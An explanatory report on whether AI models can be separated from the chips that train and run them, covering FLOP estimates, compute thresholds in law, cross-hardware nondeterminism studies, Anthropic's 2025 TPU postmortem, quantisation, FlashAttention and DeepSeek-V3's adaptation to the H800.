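# Separating AI models from their hardware, and what it means for compute thresholds

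## What it means to separate a model from its chips

An AI model such as Claude or GPT-4 consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan for multiplying and adding numbers, and weights, or parameters, which are numbers set by training. A large model has billions of weights. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The main stage, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to follow instructions or handle particular tasks. At the end, the developer has a file of weights. Anyone with that file and the code for the architecture can copy the model to other machines and run it there. Running a trained model is called inference.

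Training and inference both consist mostly of simple arithmetic repeated an enormous number of times. Developers run them on accelerators, which are chips built to do such arithmetic in parallel. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. They differ in speed, memory and how specialized they are for AI work.

Since 2023, governments have looked for a simple way to single out the most powerful models for extra legal duties, and several have chosen to measure the computing behind them. This measure makes sense if a model can be separated from its hardware, or if people can learn enough about the model from its hardware. Separability is the degree to which someone can describe, move and judge a model without reference to the chips that train or run it.

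### Why a program can change machines

The case for separability is older than AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared a digital computer to a human clerk who follows a book of fixed rules and does the working on paper. The machine holds the paper and the rule book in its store, so it can do a new job when given a new rule book. Given enough storage, one such computer can imitate any other machine that moves between distinct states. Turing called such computers universal and concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each task.

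In present-day chips the dividing line is the instruction set, a published list of the elementary commands that a chip can carry out. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, describes it as the boundary between software and hardware: a program refers only to commands on the list, and so runs on every chip that implements them, whatever the circuits look like inside. Where two makers use different lists, a compiler translates the program from one to the other. (Some proposed analog machines, whose learned values suit only one physical device, would be an exception.)

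Turing's proviso about speed matters a great deal in practice. A computer that performs a trillion operations per second could in principle train a modern language model, but the training run worked out below would take it about 200,000 years.

Rounding is a second complication. Computers store each number with limited precision. AI developers commonly use 16 bits per number, and sometimes 8 or 4. Using fewer bits saves memory and time but makes rounding coarser, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is rounded away and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 101. Chips split long sums among their circuits in different ways, so the same weights can yield slightly different results on different hardware. Van Duijn, van der Meer and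 colleagues (2026) note in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that calculations mixing several levels of precision may not even give repeatable results. One computer could imitate another's rounding exactly, as Turing's argument implies, but it would lose most of the speed for which people buy accelerators.

### Three questions

Separability therefore depends on whether a model behaves the same on any chip, whether its training takes the same number of operations on any chip, and whether its ability is fixed once it is trained.

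Whether a finished model depends on its chips is a separate question from whether the work of training it does. A set of weights can give identical answers on every accelerator even though the work of producing it depended on the hardware. For instance, a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and saves a great deal of arithmetic by sending each token through only a few of them, but as van Duijn and colleagues point out, all the sub-networks have to sit in memory. A developer whose chips are short of memory might have to train a model without experts and use more operations to reach the same quality. Conversely, two developers may follow the same training recipe on different makes of chip and perform exactly the same number of operations, but rounding will still leave them with slightly different weights.

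A model's ability is separate from whether it gives the same answers on different chips. A model that answers identically on every chip may answer better on all of them, without further training, when its operator allows it a hundred thousand tokens of working instead of a thousand. Van Duijn and colleagues list extra computing at inference, as in OpenAI's o-series of models, among the routes to progress now that good human text is running short. Conversely, a model could earn the same test scores on two chips while the wording of its answers differed.

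The distinction has practical consequences for regulators. If a model's behaviour changes with the chip, the results of a safety test on one kind of hardware may not hold on another. If the number of operations changes, two developers with equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of a legal limit because they had access to different chips. And if a model's ability keeps growing after training, a judgement made when training ends will go out of date.

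### Amounts of work and speeds of hardware

Most of these rules count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a movable decimal point. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast hardware performs it. The abbreviations look similar, and people often confuse them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the computing used in training to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

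Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use Nvidia's A100 as an example, a chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Training compute is the total FLOP performed by all the chips over the whole training run.

### Two ways of estimating training compute

Developers do not always publish their totals, and nobody tallies operations one at a time. There are two standard estimates. One starts from the model:

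training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of 6 by counting the arithmetic done for each token. When a token passes forward through the model, each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In training, a backward pass then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass needs two calculations at every layer, one for the correction to the layer's own weights and one for the error signal passed to the previous layer, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds about 4 FLOP per weight to the forward pass's 2, for a total of 6.

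The formula is an approximation. It leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in the text, which grows with the length of the text. In a model whose layers are 8,192 numbers wide, this work adds about 8% to the count for texts of 8,192 tokens and more than doubles it for texts of 131,072 tokens, according to the more detailed formula of Kaplan and colleagues. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should use the number of weights active for each token, which can be a small fraction of the total.

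The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × rated speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real job achieves. The manufacturer's rating is a theoretical peak, and large training runs fall well short of it because chips wait for data from memory or for one another across the network, or receive work that does not divide evenly among their circuits. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its public database of models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. It gives the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020 that took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

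A chip's rated speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it processes, so an outsider who does not know the precision can badly misjudge a model's compute. For MedBERT, a medical model, Epoch AI estimates that not knowing the precision or which of the chip's circuits did the calculations could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI does not adjust the operation count itself for precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one.

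A worked example shows how the estimates fit together. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Six times 70 billion times 15 trillion is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Now suppose that the developer has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilised. Together they deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the run takes about 18 days. Other hardware changes the calendar and leaves the count alone:

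| Chips | Rated speed of each (FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^15 | 40% | 18 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^15 | 40% | 9 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^15 | 30% | 12 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 10^15 | 40% | 182 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The 30% row is there because doubling a chip's rated speed does not always halve the number of days. Memory has improved more slowly than processing, so a faster chip may spend more of its time waiting for data.

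The last column stays constant because the estimate counts the arithmetic that the model's design calls for. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) calls this quantity "logical compute" and separates it from the time, power and hardware that deliver it. Under this definition, the count doesn't depend on the chip, and tricks that save arithmetic appear as gains in efficiency. Heim and Koessler instead define training compute as the operations executed over the whole training process. The two counts can differ. For example, a chip that discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later executes more operations than the model's design calls for. Lawmakers who set a limit have to specify which count they mean and which stages of training it includes, as the EU has tried to do.

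Outside estimates are also imprecise. Even for its most reliable category of estimates, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence range of a factor of three in either direction. For the model in the example, that range would be 2.1 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### Why compute tracks ability

The count matters to legislators because it is related to what a model can do. This link comes from scaling laws, patterns that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and comparing the results. Kaplan and colleagues measured each model's loss, its error in predicting text it had not seen. Loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grew together, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. By their fit, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11% if parameters and data grow in the best proportions. Intuitively, more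 parameters can hold finer detail, more text supplies more detail to hold, and compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text.

Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in ability, depending on how that compute is divided between model size and training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes Chinchilla, which used the same compute budget as an existing model, Gopher, but was a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla did better. Ability at a given level of compute also rises as training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months.

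Loss is also only a stand-in for ability. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, and the skill then seemed to appear abruptly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Van Duijn and colleagues report the objection that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under a smoother measure. That may be right about the curve, but a regulator cares whether the model gets the answer right. The scaling laws also describe pretraining. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay written mostly from the perspective of pretraining, warns that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, "changes the game yet again".

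Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but defend it as a first filter, mainly because a developer can calculate it easily and before training begins. Evaluations of what a model can do are more informative, but developers can't run them until there is a model to test.

### Three kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is a quantity of computing above which a legal duty or limit applies. Lawmakers can choose among three quantities. The most familiar is the number of operations used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. A second quantity is the rated speed of a computing cluster in operations per second, for which the same order set a separate reporting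 threshold. Such a rule applies to the owner of the hardware, whatever the hardware is doing, and covers machines that run models as well as those that train them. A third is the number of chips, and some treaty proposals limit how many anyone may bring together without supervision.

In the example above, the training run takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP on a cluster of 10,000 chips with a combined rated speed of 10^19 FLOP/s. If the developer instead buys half as many chips, each twice as fast, and utilisation stays the same, the run still takes the same number of operations and 18 days, and the cluster has the same rated speed, but the chip count falls to 5,000. A limit set as a raw chip count therefore becomes looser with each faster generation. Drafters can prevent this by expressing hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated speed.

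## One model on three kinds of chip: Claude in 2025

Anthropic runs its model Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Anthropic says it aims to give users answers of the same quality whichever chip serves their request, which makes Claude a large practical test of whether a trained model behaves the same on different hardware.

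In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping faults, two of which occurred only on TPUs.

| Fault | Chips | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | No particular chip | Sonnet 4, from August 5; main fix September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
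| Corrupted output | TPUs | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25–September 2 | No figure given |
| Compiler bug | TPUs | Haiku 3.5, late August to September 4; possibly Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4 | No figure given |

The routing error sent some ordinary short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing to handle up to a million tokens of text at once, which answered them less well. The error was unrelated to the make of chip. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much larger. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got many bad answers in a row.

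A misconfiguration of the TPU servers caused the corrupted output. The model occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The compiler bug affected token selection on TPUs. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The serving software discards the unlikely tokens and picks at random from the rest. Claude is too large for one chip, so on TPUs many chips rank the tokens together. Anthropic's code called for 16-bit probabilities, but the relevant TPU circuits work natively in 32 bits, and the compiler converted some of the steps to 32 bits to save time. Parts of the calculation could then produce different results for which token was most probable, sometimes excluding the most probable token altogether.

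Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic switched to an exact method, moved more operations to 32-bit precision and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

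Engineers could repair all three faults without changing the weights. Anthropic's evaluations had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Quality can also fall for reasons unrelated to chips or the software that drives them. When users of Claude Code complained again in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three changes in the products built around the model.

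### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

Rounding makes chips produce different results even when nothing is broken. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) use the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show how the order of addition affects the result. Their example uses BF16, a 16-bit format common in large models. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can hold only values spaced 1/128 apart, such as 1, 1.0078 and 1.0156.

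- If the chip adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043. That is more than halfway to 1.0078, so the chip rounds up to 1.0078.
- If the chip starts with 1 and adds 0.0016, it gets 1.0016 and rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which it again rounds down to 1.

With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same result here.

In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran one matrix multiplication from a small language model on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210 to find where the two chips begin to add in different orders. With each vendor's standard software, 14,738 of the 15,552 results differed, though never by more than about 0.00003. Shared code that fixed the order of the larger blocks did not help. The results matched exactly only when both chips added one product at a time. The difference therefore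 arose inside the matrix instructions, the built-in commands that multiply and add a whole block of numbers at once and give accelerators much of their speed.

Such small differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, and the model wrote "have". A single rounding step could account for this change. A model calculates a score for each token and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. BF16 scores between 16 and 32 move in steps of 0.125, and one step changes the ratio of two probabilities by a factor of e^0.125, or 1.13, which is also the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91.

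The two texts differ from that token on, because the model chooses each new token based on the ones it has already produced. They are most likely to diverge at near-ties. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities shifted when other requests shared the chip. The shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1, and were similar in size on three Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. A long answer contains more near-ties than a short one, so it has more chances to diverge.

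In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also change which sub-networks, or experts, process a token. Fuadi and colleagues compared the expert selections in OLMoE, a small open model, on the AMD and Nvidia chips. The selections matched for 99.5% of tokens in the first layer, but for only 82–85% in the last three layers.

### Different answers from the same chip

A model's output can differ between runs even on the same hardware. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero, so the software always took the most probable token, and in theory every run should have given the same text. The runs produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 runs gave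 Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab found that a user's answer depends on how busy the server is, because the batch size changes and software divides the sums differently for small and large batches. The lab ruled out a common explanation for ordinary inference, that a chip's circuits finish their work in an unpredictable order, because a GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gives the same bits every time. When the lab rewrote the routines to divide the sums the same way at every batch size, all 1,000 runs matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten routines took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, up from 26, though the lab had put little effort into making them fast.

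Yuan and colleagues measured how these differences affect test scores. They ran four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in twelve set-ups, varying the type of Nvidia GPU (A100 or L40S), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. The main test was AIME 2024, which has 30 competition mathematics problems. At temperature zero and in BF16, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. For the two non-reasoning models, it was under 2 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on AIME disappeared for all four models.

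On the A100s alone, the DeepSeek model solved anywhere from 11 to 16 of the 30 problems in BF16. This range comes from taking a single answer per problem on a short test, rather than from a large difference in ability. Yuan and colleagues also sampled 64 answers per problem, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The average score was then between 54.2% and 55.2% in all six A100 set-ups, a spread no wider than chance would produce. Averages with 32-bit arithmetic were similar, at 53.4–55.6%. With a single answer per problem at temperature zero, the 32-bit score was 43.3% every time, but this was a poor guide to the model's average performance.

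### Average ability on different makes of chip

Those averages answer the question for batch size and number of GPUs, at least for one small model. The better evidence on the make of chip dates from 2026. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, a study from the company Kamiwaza AI, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database of known facts and tested open models on their contents. At temperature zero, seven models each had scores on Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X that were within 1 percentage point of each other. Changing the temperature on one kind of chip affected the score more than changing the chip did, for the models where Roig made the comparison. Scores on Intel's Gaudi3 were also close. The exception was DeepSeek V3.1, which scored 2–3 points higher on the H200 with shorter documents. Roig suspects the serving software caused this difference, since the two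 platforms ran versions built about two months apart.

A rerun in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) more cleanly separates hardware's effect on a model's wording from its effect on ability. It ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia GPUs with the same architecture and software, using routines that keep batch size from affecting the result. Between 58% and 67% of the responses still differed in at least one token, but accuracy changed by at most 1 point.

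The choice of inference program can matter far more than the choice of chip. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with six inference programs on the same type of GPU. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% with five of the programs and 73.3% with the sixth, Ollama. If a model does much worse with one provider than with another, the software is a more likely cause than the chip.

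AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, behaves similarly, although it is not a language model. For each random seed, it generates five candidate structures and ranks them by a confidence-based score. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, found that moving from one generation of TPU to the next changed the top-ranked candidate in 18% of 300 predictions. The top candidate switched between correct and incorrect in fewer than 4%, compared with about 10% when the random seed was changed instead.

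Differences between chips can also affect a model's weights during training. Fuadi and colleagues trained a small "student" model to imitate the token probabilities of OLMoE, once with OLMoE running on Nvidia chips and once on AMD chips. The two students gave different answers to 431 questions (3.1%) on a general knowledge test. By comparison, shuffling the training data changed 2,445 answers. The two students' accuracy differed by only 0.2 points, but they scored barely above guessing, so the test could hardly have revealed a difference in ability.

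### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Developers often reduce the precision of a finished model on purpose through quantisation, which stores weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This usually means rounding each weight to the nearest of a small set of values (256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits). The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. At 8 bits they would fit on an accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, but leave little room for the working data.

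Unlike the effects described so far, quantisation changes the weights themselves. Roig tested Qwen3-235B in its standard form and in an 8-bit version. The 8-bit version's accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the H200 and 2.0 points lower on the MI300X, a larger effect than the choice between the two chips. It also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents did not contain, at a rate of 25.3% on the H200 (up from 22.8%) and 24.3% on the MI300X (up from 20.2%). The evidence on invented answers is weaker, since the standard model's own rate differed by 2.4 points between two H200 servers. The 8-bit version largely kept the standard model's ability on this task, but a 4-bit version rounds far more coarsely, so the result may not carry over.

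A model can behave differently in two formats that use the same number of bits. FP16, another 16-bit format, divides its range more finely than BF16 but cannot hold a number above 65,504. When Fuadi and colleagues converted Jais, an Arabic-centred model with 8 billion parameters, from BF16 to FP16, some intermediate values reached about 120,000 and the model stopped producing usable output. The same conversion had almost no effect on the test scores of Llama 3.1 8B.

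Chips also differ in the number formats they handle directly. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, a 2026 study of how often two formats yield identical text, left BF16 out of its tests on Nvidia's older T4 because that chip can only emulate the format in software. The study also traces much of the disagreement between formats to near-ties between the top-scoring tokens. Recalculating the final scores in 32 bits in those cases raised the share of exact matches by 3 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and GPU.

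An 8-bit copy is awkward for a regulator because it has the same training compute as the original, and so falls on the same side of any training-compute threshold, but gives somewhat worse answers. A provider could switch to it without telling anyone. Fu and colleagues point to earlier work on detecting such substitutions by comparing a service's outputs over repeated queries.

### What engineers can repair, and at what price

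Some rounding is unavoidable, but two chips that add in the same order and round by the same rule will get the same result. Fuadi and colleagues propose that chipmakers adopt a common order of addition inside their matrix instructions. Without one, developers can get close to matching results by using more precise arithmetic. When Fuadi and colleagues ran OLMoE in 32 bits on both the AMD and the Nvidia chip, 98.4% of its responses were identical, compared with about a third in BF16. Pazienza likewise got nearly all AlphaFold predictions to agree across five accelerators by raising the precision.

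On the AMD chip, calculating in 32 bits made Jais take about three times as long and use two and a half times the memory, although the model's design called for the same number of operations. The obstacle to identical behaviour on every chip is therefore mostly the extra time and memory it requires, as Turing's remark about speed would suggest.

Evidence from open models suggests that average ability usually stays within about a point across makes of chip, even without that expense. Anthropic's postmortem states the company's standard of equal quality but gives no test scores for Claude on each kind of chip.

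A model with similar average scores on two chips could also differ in its rare behaviour. It could have the same benchmark accuracy on both, yet give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests on one and never on the other. The corrupted output on TPUs was an occasional fault of this sort, and Anthropic's usual benchmarks did not catch it. The company has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

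## Algorithms fitted to particular chips: FlashAttention and DeepSeek

Open models mostly keep their average ability when they run on a different make of chip, but training is less portable. The fastest way to do a calculation depends on the chip, and developers choose designs that run well on the hardware they have. The number of operations used to train a model can therefore depend on which chips its developer could get.

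### FlashAttention: more operations in less time

FlashAttention, a program from 2022, speeds up attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with others in the text. The model calculates three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies every query by every key to get a table of scores, which is 1,024 by 1,024 for a text of 1,024 tokens. An operation called softmax then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the results in its row, giving weights that add up to 1 in each row. The model uses these weights to average the values.

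The usual software of the time wrote the whole table of attention scores to the chip's main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote out the weights and read those back. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) traced much of attention's slowness to these memory transfers. They used Nvidia's A100 chip, whose main memory delivers 1.5–2.0 terabytes per second. The memory beside its arithmetic circuits delivers about 19 terabytes per second but holds only about 20 megabytes in total. In a test on GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI model, the score tables of one layer would fill about 2.1 gigabytes at 16 bits per number.

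FlashAttention never writes out the full table. It loads a block of keys and values into the fast memory, calculates the scores for that block and adds the result to a running answer. Softmax needs the sum of a whole row, but the program loads only one block at a time, so it keeps the largest score so far and a running sum, and rescales the sum whenever it finds a larger score. Suppose a token has scores of 1 and 2 in one block and 3 and 0 in the next.

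- After the block with 1 and 2, the largest score is 2 and the sum is e^(1−2) + e^(2−2) = 1.37.
- The next block contains a 3, so the program multiplies the old sum by e^(2−3), which gives 0.50, and adds e^(3−3) + e^(0−3) = 1.05.
- The total is 1.55, the same as if the program had handled all four scores at once.

Training needs the attention weights a second time, in the backward pass. FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them, which adds operations. For the forward and backward passes together, Dao and colleagues measured:

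| | Ordinary attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention performed 13% more operations than standard attention but moved about a ninth of the data and ran 5.7 times as fast. Standard attention moved 40.3 gigabytes, which takes at least 20 milliseconds at the A100's memory speed, so faster arithmetic circuits alone could not have made it as fast as FlashAttention.

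The gain for a whole model is smaller, because attention is only part of the work. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 about three times faster than a widely used implementation, and BERT-large, a model that reads short texts, 15% faster than the record at the time. Cutting operations does not guarantee that attention runs faster. Other researchers had proposed approximate forms of attention that needed far fewer operations, but many ran no faster in practice. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes the FlashAttention family as exact methods that compete with the approximate ones on speed.

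The mathematics shows where the chip comes in. For a text of N tokens, with d numbers in each query and a fast memory of size M:

operations ∝ N² × d

main-memory traffic ∝ N² × d² / M

Only the formula for traffic includes M, the size of the chip's fast memory. Over the range that Dao and colleagues analyse, doubling M halves the traffic and doesn't change the order of the operation count. The program's block size also depends on M, so engineers have to retune the program for a new chip. Dao and colleagues wrote theirs in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

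In exact arithmetic, both methods compute the same function. With rounding, their results can differ, just as adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. These differences may cause serious problems in training. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) uses FlashAttention as its case study.

The recalculation raises the count of executed operations but not the count based on the model's design. Neither count reflects the time saved, which a developer can use for further training or longer texts. Dao and colleagues used longer texts to train GPT-2 and improved its perplexity by 0.7. They also trained the first model of this type to do better than chance on Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,000 items.

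### The hardware lottery

FlashAttention fits an existing method to an existing chip. Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that chips also influence which methods researchers adopt. In a hardware lottery, an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are the main example. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the components of today's deep networks, including backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass, but wide acceptance took about three more decades. Ordinary processors are poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need, because data has to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. GPUs, designed for graphics and video games, turned out to do them well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that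 recognized cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker's counter-example is the capsule network, an image recognition design intended to handle rotated objects better. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance fell sharply on GPUs and TPUs because chipmakers had optimized those chips for matrix multiplication, and capsule networks also depend on other operations.

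The best reply comes from *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which accepts that hardware guides research but points out that researchers can also direct the design of hardware. They help create a market for a new kind of chip if they write algorithms and software for it before it is widely available. Hooker concedes part of this, noting that chipmakers had begun to support sparse networks, in which many weights are zero. She also admits that it is hard to test how research would have developed on different chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the hardware lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on what already works, but at the risk of locking in methods that are merely expedient.

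The reply is most convincing for ideas that already have paying users. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, and it makes economic sense only if it stays in use for more than three years. A research group with an unproven idea still has to test it on chips that suit its competitors.

A weaker version of Hooker's argument applies to compute thresholds even if no better idea lost out. The scaling laws that link operations to ability describe methods that developers chose partly because they ran well on GPUs and TPUs. On very different chips, another method might be the cheapest, and the same number of operations might then produce more or less ability.

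### How DeepSeek-V3 fits the H800

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model in December 2024. It trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the team's own account of how this hardware shaped the model. The total speed of the links within a server was 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900 for the H100. The H800 mainly lost link speed rather than arithmetic speed at the precisions used for AI, so the difficulty was keeping its fast circuits supplied with data.

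V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Its expert layers contain 256 specialized experts and one shared expert. Each token goes to the shared expert and eight of the specialized ones. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter model and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both of which use all their parameters for every token.

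This saving in arithmetic requires more communication, because the experts sit on different chips and every token has to be sent to its experts and back. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), communication between servers would have taken about as long as the computation. Without a remedy, the arithmetic circuits would have been idle about half the time.

Part of the remedy is to restrict which experts a token may use. Each H800 server has eight GPUs, connected by links that carry 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, while each network card between servers carries 50. DeepSeek divided the 256 experts into eight groups of 32, put each group on its own server, and allowed a token to use experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network once for each server it uses, and the faster internal links then carry it to the GPUs that hold its experts. If a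 token's eight experts would otherwise have been on eight different servers, the rule halves its network traffic.

This rule is part of the model and affects its output. DeepSeek chose the limit to suit the layout of its own cluster, but it also trained the weights under that limit. Anyone who runs V3 on other hardware should therefore apply it too, even where a token could reach all eight groups just as easily.

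The scheduling method, DualPipe, handles most of the remaining traffic while the chips are calculating. DeepSeek split the model's layers into 16 stages and passed small batches of text through them in sequence. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends, so each group of chips has forward work from one batch and backward work from another, and can calculate on one while data for the other is in transit. This requires a second copy of the parameters in memory. DeepSeek also set aside up to 20 of each GPU's processing blocks for communication and wrote some of the code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips. Zhao and colleagues recorded about 20 seconds for each training step, including about 2 seconds when the chips were waiting for work from other stages.

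### Training in 8 bits

DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on this chip and reduces memory use and network traffic. Between 1 and 2, the 8-bit format can represent only eight values (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on up to 1.875), while BF16, a 16-bit format, can represent 128.

To limit the loss of accuracy, DeepSeek divided the numbers into small groups and gave each group its own scaling factor. Programs normally scale a whole matrix so that its largest number fits the format, which means one extreme value can cause many small ones to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek used groups of 128 intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 weights, so an extreme value affects only the numbers in its own group or block.

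The H800 has another weakness, in how it adds up 8-bit products. DeepSeek found that the chip's matrix circuits keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this produced errors of up to nearly 2%. The team therefore moved the partial total to the chip's general-purpose circuits after every 128 products and continued the sum there in 32 bits. Moving the total slows each sequence of matrix instructions, but the H800 can usually run two at once, so one calculates while the other moves its total.

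DeepSeek kept some parts of the model at higher precision, including attention and the component that chooses experts. It compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models, with about 16 and 230 billion parameters, and found that the loss differed by less than 0.25%. It did not repeat the comparison at V3's full size, because a second full-scale run would have cost too much.

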